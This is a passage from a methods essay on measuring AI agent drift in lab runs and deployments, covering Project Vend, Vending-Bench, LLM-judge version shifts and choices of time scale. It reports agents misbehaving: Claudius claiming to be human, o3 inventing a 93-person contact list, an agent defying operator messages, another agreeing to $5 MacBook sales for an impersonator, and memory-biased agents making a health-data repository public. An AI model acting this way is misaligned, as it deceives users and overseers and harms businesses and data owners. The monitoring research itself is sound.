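where y is the behavioural measure and S(t) is 0 before the intervention and 1 from then on. The starting level is a and the original slope is b. The jump at the intervention is c, and d is the change in slope afterwards. The model extends the old line past T and credits the intervention with any departure from it. That is fair only if the old trend would have continued and nothing else changed at the same time.

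Suppose the invented refund shop had tested its agent every week, and violations had risen by a steady 0.15 points a week to 4% in week 13. Extending that line gives about 6% in week 26, but the actual reading was 13%. If the shop had switched models in week 13, the method would attribute the extra 7 points to the new model. But requests also tripled that week, and no analysis of this one series could divide the 7 points between the two causes. If the shop had switched models six weeks later, the old model would have handled the heavy traffic for six weeks, making the two effects easier to separate. Project Vend's changes overlapped in much the same way, so its chart supports the claim that the changes helped as a whole but gives little evidence about any single one.

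Some changes to a deployment can affect the measure directly, as well as the agent. When Anthropic opened a machine in London, total profit could rise because there were more customers, even if Claudius ran each machine as before. Profit per machine would avoid that problem.

The timing of interventions also makes their effects hard to judge, because operators step in when things look worst, and the worst moments often pass by themselves. Claudius claimed to be a person, then stopped without any repair. If someone had rewritten its prompt that same morning, the rewrite would have seemed to cause the recovery. At the protest station, Andon Labs first sent the agent automated encouragement, which it took as coming from an authority and defied. The station has run on Claude Opus 4.7 since April and has apparently been steadier, but the news had also changed by then, so the new model may not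 be the cause.

Other interventions continue throughout a deployment. Andon Labs sends its vending agents a daily message asking them to reflect on their goals and actions. The company introduced the message to monitor them, but it goes to the working agent rather than a copy, so it may influence what the agent does next. The company also found that reminders about profit, whether from staff or a friendly customer, helped keep an agent on track. The Village automatically nudges idle agents, so a curve of idle time partly reflects how well the nudge works. Splitting the series won't remove these influences, so a laboratory has to reproduce them at the same rate per interaction or per day as in the deployment.

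Human review also keeps some behaviour out of some records. One vending agent drafted an email asking the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to license its algorithms to the shop, but a reviewer stopped it. Another agreed to sell MacBooks for $5 each to someone posing as an Andon Labs employee, but a person had to approve the purchase and no order went out. A log of completed actions would omit both cases, even though a laboratory that lets its agents act freely would count them.

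The part of a history before the first change is usually the cleanest to compare with a laboratory run, but it tends to be short. GPT-4o's whole stay in the Village lasted 13 days, and Project Vend's first phase lasted about a month.

### Agents that drop out

A record can also be biased by which agents remain in it. The Village's organisers retire agents that can't use the software or that get in the others' way. Grok 4 never mastered the tools. The organisers removed o3 after it had spent months spreading invented information, including a contact list of 93 people on which the other agents wasted more than eight hours. An average over the agents still running in December would therefore understate how much fabrication the project had produced.

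The reason an agent leaves matters because its curve may simply stop early when its maker releases a successor, but if it leaves because of the behaviour under study, the rest of the curve is missing because it would have been bad. A retired agent can also return with its memory intact, so there is a gap in calendar time but not in the agent's experience.

The refund example shows how large the distortion could be if many shops used the agent and violation rates after 5,200 requests followed a bell curve with the laboratory's mean of 10% and standard deviation of 2 points. If every agent above 12% has been shut down by then, about 16% of the agents are missing. The survivors average 9.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The average barely changes, but the record loses the worst cases, which a safety researcher most needs to see. The laboratory can make the two records comparable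 by applying the shops' rule to its own runs and stopping any that pass 12%. It should also report how many it stopped, because a deployment that loses one agent in six does not match a laboratory that loses half of its runs, even if the survivors look similar.

Research projects distort the record less in this respect than businesses would. Anthropic concluded after the first phase that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business. A commercial owner might have ended the trial there, but Anthropic kept the shop open because the failures were informative, so the history includes its bad months. A company that publishes only the deployments it chose to continue would leave them out.

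### Vending-Bench beside Project Vend

Vending-Bench and Project Vend are the closest thing to a matched pair of simulation and deployment, since Andon Labs worked on both and Anthropic describes the shop as the logical next step after the simulation. The real shop lost money, whereas in the simulation Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who ran the same business, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*.

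| | Vending-Bench (2025) | Project Vend, first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Nine models, among them Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Runs | Five per model | One |
| Customers | A sales formula | Anthropic employees, who could message the agent |
| Suppliers | GPT-4o writing as suppliers | Andon Labs, without the agent's knowledge |
| Length | Up to 222 simulated days | About a month |
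| Outcome | Final net worth | Net value over time |

Petersson told PYMNTS that the real world is more complex, but that the gap arose mainly because human customers could talk to the agent. The first phase fits this explanation. The discounts, the free items and the craze for metal cubes all began with messages from employees, whereas the simulation used a formula to generate sales and had no customers who could send messages. Anthropic likewise concluded that simulations "only get you so far", and valued the shop for the variety of situations that nobody had thought to simulate.

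Compressed and real runs can also differ in how many requests the agent handles at once. In a later demonstration, about 25 journalists at Fortune placed orders with an Andon Labs agent called Vendo. Lichtenberg reports that simultaneous requests overwhelmed the agent, which lost track of some orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and rushed to order everything the night before the event. Petersson said that the agent does well with a single task but struggles with a hundred at once. A compressed run that sends requests one at a time would never produce this failure, and one that sends them all together to save time might produce it far too often.

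These explanations are plausible, but comparing the shop with the simulation can't confirm them. The shop used a different model, tools and suppliers, and any of these could have contributed to the loss. Running Sonnet 3.7 through Vending-Bench once with the sales formula and once with simulated customers who haggle would isolate the effect of conversation.

Even if the same model had run both businesses, their balances would be hard to compare. The published comparison gives no equivalence margin, and a margin in dollars would mean little because the businesses differ in prices, costs and number of customers. A falling balance also does not establish drift, since Claudius may have been equally generous throughout.

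The simulated and real histories are also becoming less independent. Andon Labs uses what it learns from its real boutique to improve its benchmarks, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). That should make the simulations more realistic, but the boutique's history can't serve as held-out data for any simulation it has helped to shape.

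## Behavioural measures that mean the same in both records

A good behavioural measure depends almost entirely on the agent's conduct, unlike a bank balance. Finding one requires choosing what to count and then checking the counts, which often come from another language model.

### What a measure has to pass

A measure has to be calculated the same way in both records, so it can use only data that both contain. A laboratory can store every tool call, memory update and line of written reasoning, while a shop may keep only its messages to customers and the refunds it paid. A measure that uses the agent's reasoning could then be calculated only from the laboratory's record. Choosing the measures before the deployment starts lets the shop save the data they need and stops anyone from later picking the measures that happen to agree.

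Scoring the same material twice should give nearly the same result. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Two people independently checked 80 of its conversations for defects. They agreed on 72 (90%), but mostly because neither found a defect. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9. If the first had scored a deployment and the second a laboratory run, the defect rates would have been 19% and 11% for the same behaviour.

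A measure should also rise when an agent is known to have drifted and stay steady when it has not. Researchers can check both by deliberately introducing a cause of drift. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories of a user's private habits, such as always buying the cheapest option, and then professional tasks in which those habits were irrelevant. They used a fixed rule to count the share of critical tool settings that changed for the worse compared with an agent without memories. Across eight models, the share was 38 to 83% with the biased memories and 5 to 12% with neutral ones of the same length and format. The neutral memories control for the effect of having any memory, so that the effect of a harmful one can be measured separately.

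Dabas and colleagues refined their scenarios over several rounds to produce as much drift as possible, so their result shows that the measure detects large changes, but not whether it detects small ones. They also found that a small fraction of biased memories could cause nearly the full effect. This measure might therefore level off while the agent's memory kept getting worse. The refund laboratory could test this by planting one bad note in a copy of its agent, then five, then twenty, and recording the violation rate each time.

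Finally, the measure should relate to a harm that someone cares about. A match in a radio presenter's catchphrase, for example, would reveal little about safety. One of the settings that Dabas and colleagues tested in real tools changed a code repository holding regulated health data from private to public.

### Probes, logs and distances

Probes keep the questions constant, but they require saved copies of the agent. If the refund shop kept no copy of its agent's notes from week 13, nobody can probe the week-13 agent later. A fixed list of questions also misses any kind of misconduct its writers did not think of.

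Logs record what the agent did, and researchers can score them afterwards. But the work changes over time, as it does in the Enron mailbox. Suppose the refund agent wrongly grants 20% of the requests that don't qualify. If such requests grow from 10% to 30% of the total, improper refunds rise from 2 to 6 per 100 requests without any change in the agent. Dividing improper refunds by the number of requests that don't qualify removes this effect, but it won't help if those requests also become more persuasive.

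Another option is to compare how often the agent takes each kind of action, which doesn't require judging whether an action was right. Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, simulated an agent with six tools that gradually moved from reading data to writing and sending it. The share of low-risk tools fell from 72% in the first 50 steps to 26% in the last 50, while the count of rule violations stayed at zero. The count could not have risen, because none of the six tools broke a rule. A violation count could miss the same kind of drift in a real deployment whose rules forbid only a few specific actions.

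The Jensen–Shannon divergence expresses the difference between two such mixes as one number. Let P(a) be the share of action a in one mix, Q(a) its share in the other, and M(a) the average of the two. Then

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(a) log₂[P(a)/M(a)] + ½ Σ Q(a) log₂[Q(a)/M(a)]

where each sum runs over all the actions. The result is 0 when the mixes are identical and 1 when they have no action in common. Suppose the refund agent at first approves half of its requests and refuses half, and later approves 80%. The average mix is 65% approvals and 35% refusals. The first sum comes to 0.068 and the second to 0.078, so the divergence is 0.073.

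The number measures how far an agent's mix has moved, but not in which direction. An agent that moved to 80% refusals would also be 0.073 from its starting mix. A laboratory agent that grew lenient and a real agent that grew strict would produce the same curve, even though their final mixes are 0.278 apart. Comparing the laboratory's mix directly with the deployment's avoids this mistake.

Chance differences between batches also raise the average divergence, because divergence can't be negative. Two batches of 50 actions from an unchanged agent that uses 20 tools equally often would have a divergence of about 0.17 on average, more than twice that in the refund example. Both records therefore need batches of the same size, and the baseline has to come from an unchanged agent.

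The reference mix should also stay fixed. Fernandez tried a detector that compared the agent with its own running history. In the simulation described above, the detector's reading climbed to 0.388 and then fell to 0.270 within 40 steps, because the history had come to include the drifted behaviour.

### When an index hides its parts

A composite index combines several measures into a weighted sum. Fernandez's index gives a weight of 0.40 to the divergence in tool use, 0.35 to the average riskiness of the tools, and 0.25 to changes in how many times the agent hands a task to other agents. By the end of one simulation, the agent was choosing risky tools about 10% of the time, and by the end of another, about 20%, yet the index finished at 0.217 and 0.213 respectively.

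Components can also cancel each other out entirely. In this invented example, the refund shop applies the same three weights to three kinds of error:

| | Weight | Both at the start | Laboratory at the end | Deployment at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper refunds | 0.40 | 10% | 17% | 3% |
| Wrongful refusals | 0.35 | 10% | 2% | 18% |
| Privacy slips | 0.25 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Weighted index | | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

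The laboratory agent has become too generous and the real one turns away customers who are owed money, yet the index stays flat in both records and matches perfectly. More runs would not reveal the problem, because it comes from adding the index's components together.

An index can also start well above zero. Fernandez's index was 0.154 during the first 50 steps, before any drift, partly because one component measures how risky the tools are rather than how much that risk has changed. Rath's stability index has a different flaw, since it also counts people's interventions. An index may still be useful as a summary, but each component needs its own curve and margin.

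### The scorer as an instrument

Simple code can score a probe with a known answer. For free text, researchers often use a judge, a language model that reads an answer and grades it. Companies replace these models regularly. One version of a judge can score 20 two-day laboratory runs within a week, but a shop that grades its agent's work as it comes in may use several versions over six months. Any jump in scores caused by a change of version then appears only in the deployment curve.

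Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured such jumps by having the old and new versions of three openly available models score the same 348 machine learning research proposals. Of these, 48 served as anchors, a test set that included some proposals known to be sound and some known to be flawed. The table gives the shifts, in standard deviations of the scores, and how much of the top-scoring 30% changed.

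| Change of judge | Shift on the anchors | Shift on other proposals | Top 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

Newer judges were therefore not reliably stricter. The smaller Gemma shift is also compatible with no change. Part of the turnover at the top is noise, because the same version gives somewhat different scores when it grades a proposal twice. Beyond this, the new versions added 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

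The Mistral average hides the worst failure. The new version gave 93% of the 300 other proposals the same score, even though its comments were still specific to each proposal and its lists of defects still distinguished flawed proposals from sound ones. A judge like this would give almost any agent nearly constant scores over time, so if it scored both records, they would seem to match.

Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of failure, each with its own remedy:

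- The origin moves when the judge becomes stricter or more lenient but keeps items in the same order. Calibrating on anchors can correct this.
- The order changes when some items overtake others. No formula applied to the old scores can recover the new order, so the items need rescoring.
- Resolution is lost when different items receive the same score. The new judge should stay out of use.

Gemma changed mainly in how it ordered the proposals. The new version scored the weakest third 0.80 standard deviations lower than the old version did, and the strongest third 0.43 higher. If an agent's answers went from good to bad, switching to the new version midway would exaggerate the decline, and subtracting the average shift in scores would not correct this.

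About 200 calls to the new judge on anchor items can identify the kind of failure. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds for this check after seeing much of their data, but then kept them fixed and got the right diagnosis on two more pairs of models.

The safest remedy in a drift comparison is to keep the transcripts from both sides and rescore them all at the end with one frozen judge. The judge's instructions have to be frozen too. When Zhang and Yang reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the spread of the new Mistral version's scores on the anchors rose from 0.31 to 0.53 points. The old version's spread was 0.94 points under the original wording.

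Anchor items with human labels should be mixed in with the transcripts. Since the anchors and their labels stay the same, only a change in the judge can move their scores. This matters most when the judge runs on a company's servers and may change without notice. Detecting such a change takes many anchors. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a monitoring system whose judge was replaced with a real newer version. The replacement shifted average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 anchors and one check for every 20 items, the system detected the change in 7% of runs. With 200 anchors and one check for every five items, it detected the change in all runs on one dataset and 83% on another.

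Checking more often with an ordinary significance test is not a substitute, because each repeated test adds another chance of a false alarm. When Li reran such a test after every new anchor score, a common practice, it gave a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Li's own method uses a test designed for repeated checks, which gave false alarms in about 3% of runs.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

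A judge can miss violations or flag compliant answers, and both mistakes affect the reported rate. Suppose the refund agent violates policy in 10% of its answers, and the judge catches 90% of violations and clears 98% of compliant answers. Out of 1,000 answers, it correctly flags 90 of the 100 violations and wrongly flags 18 of the 900 compliant answers, so it reports a rate of 10.8%. If a replacement judge still catches 90% of violations but clears only 95% of compliant answers, the false flags rise to 45 and the reported rate to 13.5%. The reported rate has risen by 2.7 points, nearly all of the laboratory's 3-point margin, even though the agent hasn't changed.

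If r is the reported rate, s the share of violations the judge catches (its sensitivity) and c the share of compliant answers it clears (its specificity), the true rate t is

t = (r + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

This gives 0.088/0.88 for the first judge and 0.085/0.85 for its successor, both of which equal 10%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models.

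In practice s and c are estimates too. They come from answers that people have labelled, and a small set of labels adds uncertainty of its own. With n judged answers, m₁ labelled violations and m₀ labelled compliant answers, the standard error of t is approximately

√[ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − t)² c(1 − c)/m₀ + t² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s + c − 1)

For the first judge, 1,000 answers would give a 95% interval of about ±2.2 points if s and c were known exactly. With 100 labelled answers of each kind, the interval widens to ±3.6 points, which is more than the margin. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from c, because compliant answers are so common that a small error in clearing them produces many false flags. The shop should therefore devote most of its additional labelling to compliant answers. Lee and colleagues propose an adaptive version of this idea that uses a small pilot set to decide how to divide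 the remaining labels.

These calculations assume that answers are independent, but answers from the same conversation often are not. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles the same problem in scientific peer reviews by resampling whole papers, along with the judge's error rates, to compute the interval. The judge, GPT-5.4, recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs of items and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. A drift study could resample whole conversations or whole runs in the same way.

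A frozen judge may also make different mistakes on the two records. Zhou and colleagues found that real customers write shorter and less polite messages than simulated ones. A judge may misread the real messages more often. If it cleared 98% of compliant answers in the laboratory and 95% in the deployment, the same false gap of 2.7 points would appear. Each record therefore needs its own labelled sample.

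*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how large the error from a shared sample can be. On a set of biology questions, one model was 4.8 points more accurate than another. The judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. The judge was much worse at grading the more accurate model, for which s + c − 1 was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for the other. Using separate error rates removed the confident wrong answer but left an interval from −64 to +53 points. When s + c − 1 is that close to zero, the laboratory needs a better judge or more human scoring.

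### When the count is zero

The most serious harms may never occur during a test. Suppose none of the refund agent's 1,000 probe answers reveals another customer's card number. The true rate need not be zero. If no event occurs in N independent trials, the upper 95% limit on its probability is

1 − 0.05^(1/N)

which is close to 3/N once N is above about 30. For 1,000 probes the limit is 0.3%. At 300 requests a week, a rate that high would mean roughly one leak a week.

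Small samples leave much wider limits. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) applies the formula to a control group in which none of 20 components set off a false signal, and so reports an upper limit of 13.9% instead of a false-alarm rate of zero. The formula can also be used to work out how much testing a claim needs. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to show, with 90% confidence, that failures occur in at most 5% of episodes.

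Two records without leaks don't establish a match. If the laboratory agent leaked once in a million answers and the real one once in a thousand, the real one would have a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 probes without a leak. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that more testing without a leak lowers the upper limit on the leak rate but leaves the lower limit at zero. Measuring a more frequent step on the way to a leak, such as skipping an identity check, makes differences between the two records easier to detect.

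The upper limit also depends on whether requests or runs are counted. If the shop's agent answers 5,200 requests without a leak, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.06% per request. But the formula assumes that requests are independent, and they are not, because one bad note can affect hundreds of later answers. Counting whole runs avoids that assumption but gives much looser limits. The upper limit on the share of runs with a leak is 13.9% after twenty clean laboratory runs and 95% after a single clean deployment.

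How much a zero count rules out also depends on how reliably the scorer detects the event. If a judge flags nothing in 1,000 answers and catches 90% of leaks, the upper limit on the leak rate rises from 0.3% to 0.33%. If it catches only 20%, the limit is 1.5%, and if it catches none, the zero provides no limit. The coffee-ordering agent's automatic gate came close to catching none. It passed all 100 conversations in one batch, in which a human reviewer confirmed 23 separate defects.

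The judge had detected many such problems. In another set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faulty order confirmations or shopping carts. Its scoring sheet had no category for them, so it filed 113 under "brand voice". The gate did not use those scores, because it responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks. Zhang and colleagues generated the conversations to be difficult, so their defect count does not estimate the rate among real customers. It does show that a gate should have to catch some planted failures before anyone relies on a count of zero from it.

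Harms that take several steps need a different calculation, which depends on what the agent keeps after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a dangerous four-step task in which an agent fails all ten trials at each step. If every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the beginning, this record supports the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports the same limit for only 10 attempts. An agent with a memory may well keep some of its progress.

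The calculation also assumes that the agent never becomes more likely to succeed at a step than it was in the tests. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that the tests don't check this. An agent that learns from its failed attempts could break the assumption, so the trials would have to be repeated on later copies of its memory.

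## Which clock to align on: steps, interactions, updates or calendar time

The clock on the horizontal axis of a drift curve needs to be chosen as carefully as the measure on the vertical axis. In the refund example, week 13 of the deployment pairs with a laboratory reading of 4% if the researchers count requests and 6% if they count days. The right choice depends on what makes the agent change, because a clock is useful only if equal readings on it represent equal amounts of whatever causes the drift.

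### What each clock counts

| Clock | What it counts | Drift it should track |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Single actions, such as tool calls or messages | Losing sight of the goal as text piles up within a task |
| Interactions | Completed requests or conversations | Habits the agent picks up from the people it serves |
| Memory updates | Rewrites of the memory | Facts lost or distorted through summarising |
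| Stored entries | Notes written so far | Confusion between similar notes |
| Training updates | Changes to the weights | Behaviour learned from rewards or examples |
| Calendar days | Time in the outside world | Prices, rules or news moving away from what the agent remembers |

Several of these counts usually rise together, but how closely depends on the software. If the shop's system condenses the agent's notes every night, it has rewritten the memory 91 times by week 13 and 182 times by week 26, in proportion to calendar time. If it condenses them after every 50 requests, the totals are 26 and 104, in proportion to the number of requests. The mechanism is the same in both cases, so counting the rewrites is safer than guessing which other clock they follow.

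Some of the counts are awkward to use as clocks. *Multiple Time Scales in Survival Analysis* (Duchesne, 1999), a thesis on choosing between measures of age or use, requires that a time scale never decrease. The number of notes in a memory can decrease, as it did in the AgingBench timeline where one update deleted 86 notes and left 5. The number of notes ever written can't decrease, but confusion presumably depends on the notes still in memory.

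Duchesne also assumes that an item's usage is external, meaning that it does not depend on the item's condition. That is reasonable for a car's mileage, which the driver decides. But an agent partly decides how many steps it takes and how many notes it writes. When o3-mini got stuck in its simulated vending business, a step clock would have advanced by about 1,300 messages while the business made no progress. Similarly, if one agent drifts twice as fast per request as another and also writes twice as many notes, their curves could coincide when plotted against notes, hiding the difference that matters to the shop. Requests and calendar days are less affected by this problem, though a generous agent can increase the number of requests by attracting more claims.

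### Several causes at once

Drift with more than one cause may have no single correct clock. Suppose that requests and nightly condensing both increase the refund agent's violations, and that the laboratory schedules the condensing by its simulated date. At week 13, the deployment had handled 1,300 requests and had 91 rewrites from condensing. At its steady pace, the laboratory run has only about 45 rewrites after 1,300 requests and doesn't reach 91 until 2,600 requests, so no point in the run matches the deployment on both counts.

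If the two effects simply add up, a combined clock solves the problem:

t = n + ηm

Here n is the number of requests, m is the number of rewrites, and η is the number of requests that cause as much drift as one rewrite. If η were about 29, week 13 would correspond to about 1,950 laboratory requests, where the mean violation rate is roughly 5%.

The effects may not be additive, though. A rewrite could do more damage when the memory is full than when it is nearly empty, and then the order of events would matter as well as the totals. Different measures may also need different clocks, because forgetting could depend on the number of rewrites and leniency on the number of requests. *Statistical analysis of time to event data with multiple time scales* (2026) gives a similar example from medicine. Researchers can plot deaths among cancer patients against age, time since diagnosis or time since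 treatment, and each scale is a proxy for a different process in the body.

### Execution time and calendar time

Software engineers faced the choice of clock in the 1970s. According to Lyu (2002), in *Software Reliability Theory*, models of software failure used only calendar time until 1975, and the curve that fitted best varied from project to project. John Musa, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, suspected that the choice of clock was the cause. Musa (1975), in *A theory of software reliability and its application*, instead used execution time, the time a processor spends running the program, because a program can't fail while it isn't running. Lyu reports that this removed the effect of uneven use, made the models simpler and improved their predictions.

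Managers still needed dates, so Musa converted execution time into calendar time in a separate step. A worked case in *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) shows why a fixed ratio between the two was not enough. A system had used 11.03 hours of processor time over 73 days of testing. By the model's estimate, it needed another 4.93 hours to reach its reliability target, and these would take 3.28 days. At the earlier pace, they would have taken about 33 days. The conversion accounted for the staff and computers available for testing, so the failure model could omit them.

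A count of requests is the closest equivalent to execution time for the refund agent, and Lyu lists transactions among the acceptable substitutes. It works only if the mix of requests stays the same. Testers sometimes change the mix deliberately by leaving out repetitive cases that are unlikely to reveal anything new. In Musa and Ackerman's example, this made failures twice as frequent in testing as the engineers expected in use. A lab test of the refund agent that skipped routine requests to save money might likewise show more drift per request than the shop would see.

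Another weakness of the analogy is that Musa's programs changed when somebody corrected them, whereas an agent's notes can change overnight with no customer involved, which execution time would not capture.

### Agents that wake on a timer

For an agent that works on a schedule, the number of times it has woken up seems like a natural clock. OpenClaw is open-source software that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer. By default, its "heartbeat" wakes the agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist. Many OpenClaw agents post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 40 days of activity there, long enough for 1,920 heartbeats per agent at that rate.

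The agents' activity did not follow the schedule. Of the 100 most active agents that were still posting near the end, 99 acted at highly irregular intervals, in rapid bursts separated by idle gaps. The busiest made 58,995 posts and comments, or about 31 per heartbeat if it never missed one. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes the schedule as one visit about every four hours, and cites an analysis that also found no reliable four-hour rhythm in the posts.

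These 100 agents are not typical, because Zerhoudi and colleagues picked them for their volume. The busiest one's median gap was 0.012 seconds, far too short for a model to read a post and answer it, so some of the accounts may be running scripts that ignore the heartbeat. Even for agents that follow it, the schedule would be a poor guide to experience, because what happens at each heartbeat can change. Daily posts on Moltbook halved after the platform redesigned its heartbeat instructions in March.

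Calendar days would be no better here. Of the agents that had acted at least five times, 93% had stopped acting on the site more than two days before the data ended, but their calendar age kept rising. A deployment history therefore needs a time stamp for every action and every change to memory, because nobody can recover the number of actions or changes from the timer settings.

### Running more often or stressing harder

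Engineers have long compressed years of wear into months, either by using a product more often or by subjecting it to harsher conditions such as heat or high voltage. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) separates these two methods, which are easy to confuse in work on agents.

Their example of more frequent use is a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at 8 loads a week. At 112 loads a week, the median falls to about 10 months. Both figures come to roughly 5,000 loads because the calculation assumes that the bearing survives the same number of loads at either pace. This assumption can fail when the machine cycles too fast, which engineers call reciprocity breakdown. *Accelerated life tests at higher usage rates* (Yang, 2005) therefore includes the effect of usage rate in its model.

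Testing under harsher conditions requires more knowledge, because the engineer has to know how the damage depends on the stress and then extrapolate from the test to normal use. Escobar and Meeker warn that a curve can fit the test data very well and still give nonsense outside the range of those data.

Sending the refund agent its usual requests at 91 times the usual speed is more frequent use. Making the customers ruder is stress, and so are AgingBench's overloaded sessions. Counting sessions can't convert a stressed run to the deployment's clock, because nobody knows how many ordinary sessions each stressed session equals. The short experiments that press an agent to abandon its goal have the same limitation. They resemble what Escobar and Meeker call qualitative tests, which look for weaknesses and are a risky basis for predicting normal use. In one case they cite, engineers made a costly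 effort to remove a fault that would never have occurred outside the test.

Even when the requests are of the usual kind, a faster rate could change an agent, for instance because complaints arrive late. If a customer disputes a decision after a week, the agent has handled about 100 more requests by then in the shop's quiet months and 300 in its busy ones. In a laboratory where simulated customers answer at once, the agent gets the correction before it handles another case. The agents in all three settings may write the same note, but they will have made very different numbers of uncorrected decisions before writing it.

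### Criteria for choosing a scale

Farewell and Cox (1979), in *A Note on Multiple Time Scales in Life Testing*, looked for a single scale that would explain when failures occur simply and account for as much of the variation as possible "in some sense". Duchesne points out that they offered a way to check a proposed scale but no exact definition of a good one.

In *Choice of the best time scale for system reliability analysis* (1993), Khaim Kordonsky and Ilya Gertsbakh proposed that the best time scale is the one on which lifetimes have the smallest coefficient of variation, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. Dividing by the mean makes scales with different units comparable.

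Gertsbakh's memoir of his former teacher, *Kh. B. Kordonsky*, illustrates the rule with an invented device. A quarter of the devices fail after 1,000 hours and 5,000 cycles, half after 3,000 of each, and a quarter after 5,000 hours and 1,000 cycles. The coefficient of variation is 0.47 in both hours and cycles. But hours plus cycles always comes to 6,000 at failure, so the coefficient is zero on the combined scale. An owner who replaced each device just before its combined total reached 6,000 would spend less than half as much per hour as one who had to replace them all before 1,000 hours.

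A technical weakness of the rule is that it can favor one clock over another even when both put every event in the same order. Taking the square root of every lifetime roughly halves a small coefficient of variation, so "the square root of requests" would rank above "requests". Duchesne proves that the rule finds the right scale within certain families of formulas, but sees no obvious reason why it should do so in general. The rule also needs many lifetimes, and a single deployment provides at most one.

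Duchesne's own definition avoids the square-root problem. Let X be the calendar time at which an item fails and Z its history of use. A scale t is ideal if

Pr(X ≥ x | Z) = G(t)

where t is the reading on the scale at calendar time x, and G is a strictly decreasing function that is the same for every history. Two aircraft with the same reading then have the same chance of having lasted that long, however their owners flew them. It follows that lifetimes on an ideal scale are unrelated to patterns of use, which researchers can check by plotting one against the other. Duchesne and Lawless (2000), in *Alternative time scales and failure time models*, took up the same question.

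An ideal scale always exists, because an item's accumulated risk of failure is one, so the useful finding is a simple scale that passes the check. Duchesne looked for one using 30 steel specimens that had gone through different mixtures of strong and weak loads. One strong load did about as much damage as 6.8 weak ones, and on that combined scale the lifetimes showed no trend with the type of loading. A similar formula failed for aluminium specimens. Even with the best combination of loads, lifetimes differed between loading programmes (p = 0.013), so the best clock in a family can still be wrong.

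Data from uniform use can't identify the right clock. For 40 locomotive motors, mileage and days in service were almost proportional, so the confidence interval for the right mixture of the two covered nearly the whole range from days alone to miles alone.

Where patterns of use differ, the scale on which lifetimes vary least can point to a cause. Kordonsky and Gertsbakh studied cracks where an aircraft's wing joins its body. Engineers disagreed over whether engine vibration or hard landings caused them. Lifetimes varied less when measured in flight hours than in landings, which favoured vibration. Duchesne reached the same conclusion after allowing for combinations of the two scales.

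Drift usually has no single moment of failure. Researchers can define one as the point when the violation rate first passes a threshold such as 5%, although this discards most of the curve. Alternatively, they can apply Duchesne's idea to the whole trajectory. On the right clock, agents with the same reading should have the same average behaviour, regardless of how quickly they reached it.

### What week 13 can decide

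The refund agent's reading at week 13 fits the request clock exactly and lies 2 points below the calendar clock's prediction. To judge that distance, the researchers need the spread of single runs at the 6% point, which is 1.3 points, plus a little for the uncertainty in the mean of twenty runs:

2 / (1.3 × √(1 + 1/20)) ≈ 1.5

A distance of 1.5 standard errors is unremarkable, because a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 15% of the time if the calendar clock were right and the deployment behaved like one more laboratory run. If the spreads are bell-shaped, a reading of 4% is about four times as likely on the request clock as on the calendar clock, which favours the request clock but doesn't rule out the calendar clock.

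Reading the agent at another week would not have helped much. The two clocks' predictions differ most at week 13, when the traffic triples, but by only about 1.4 points at week 17. At week 26 both predict 10%. The rise from one reading to the next is more informative. It was 9 points, compared with a predicted 6 on requests and 4 on days. But judging that difference requires knowing how much the rise varies between laboratory runs, so the laboratory has to keep each run's whole curve as well as the averages.

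### Running the laboratory at several speeds

Experimenters can separate the clocks much better in the laboratory than in the shop, because they control the pace there. Duchesne advises running items under as many patterns of use as possible. In simulations, 100 items with similar use were far too few to identify a time scale, but the 30 steel specimens were enough because their loads differed so much.

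For the refund agent, four set-ups of 91 simulated days would be enough. The last three columns show the final violation rate that each clock predicts, assuming the same steady drift as in the original runs (8 points over 5,200 requests, 182 rewrites and 182 days).

| Set-up | Requests | Rewrites | Requests matter | Rewrites matter | Days matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: 100 requests a week, nightly rewriting | 1,300 | 91 | 4% | 6% | 6% |
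| Fast: 300 requests a week, nightly rewriting | 3,900 | 91 | 8% | 6% | 6% |
| Slow, with weekly rewriting | 1,300 | 13 | 4% | 2.6% | 6% |
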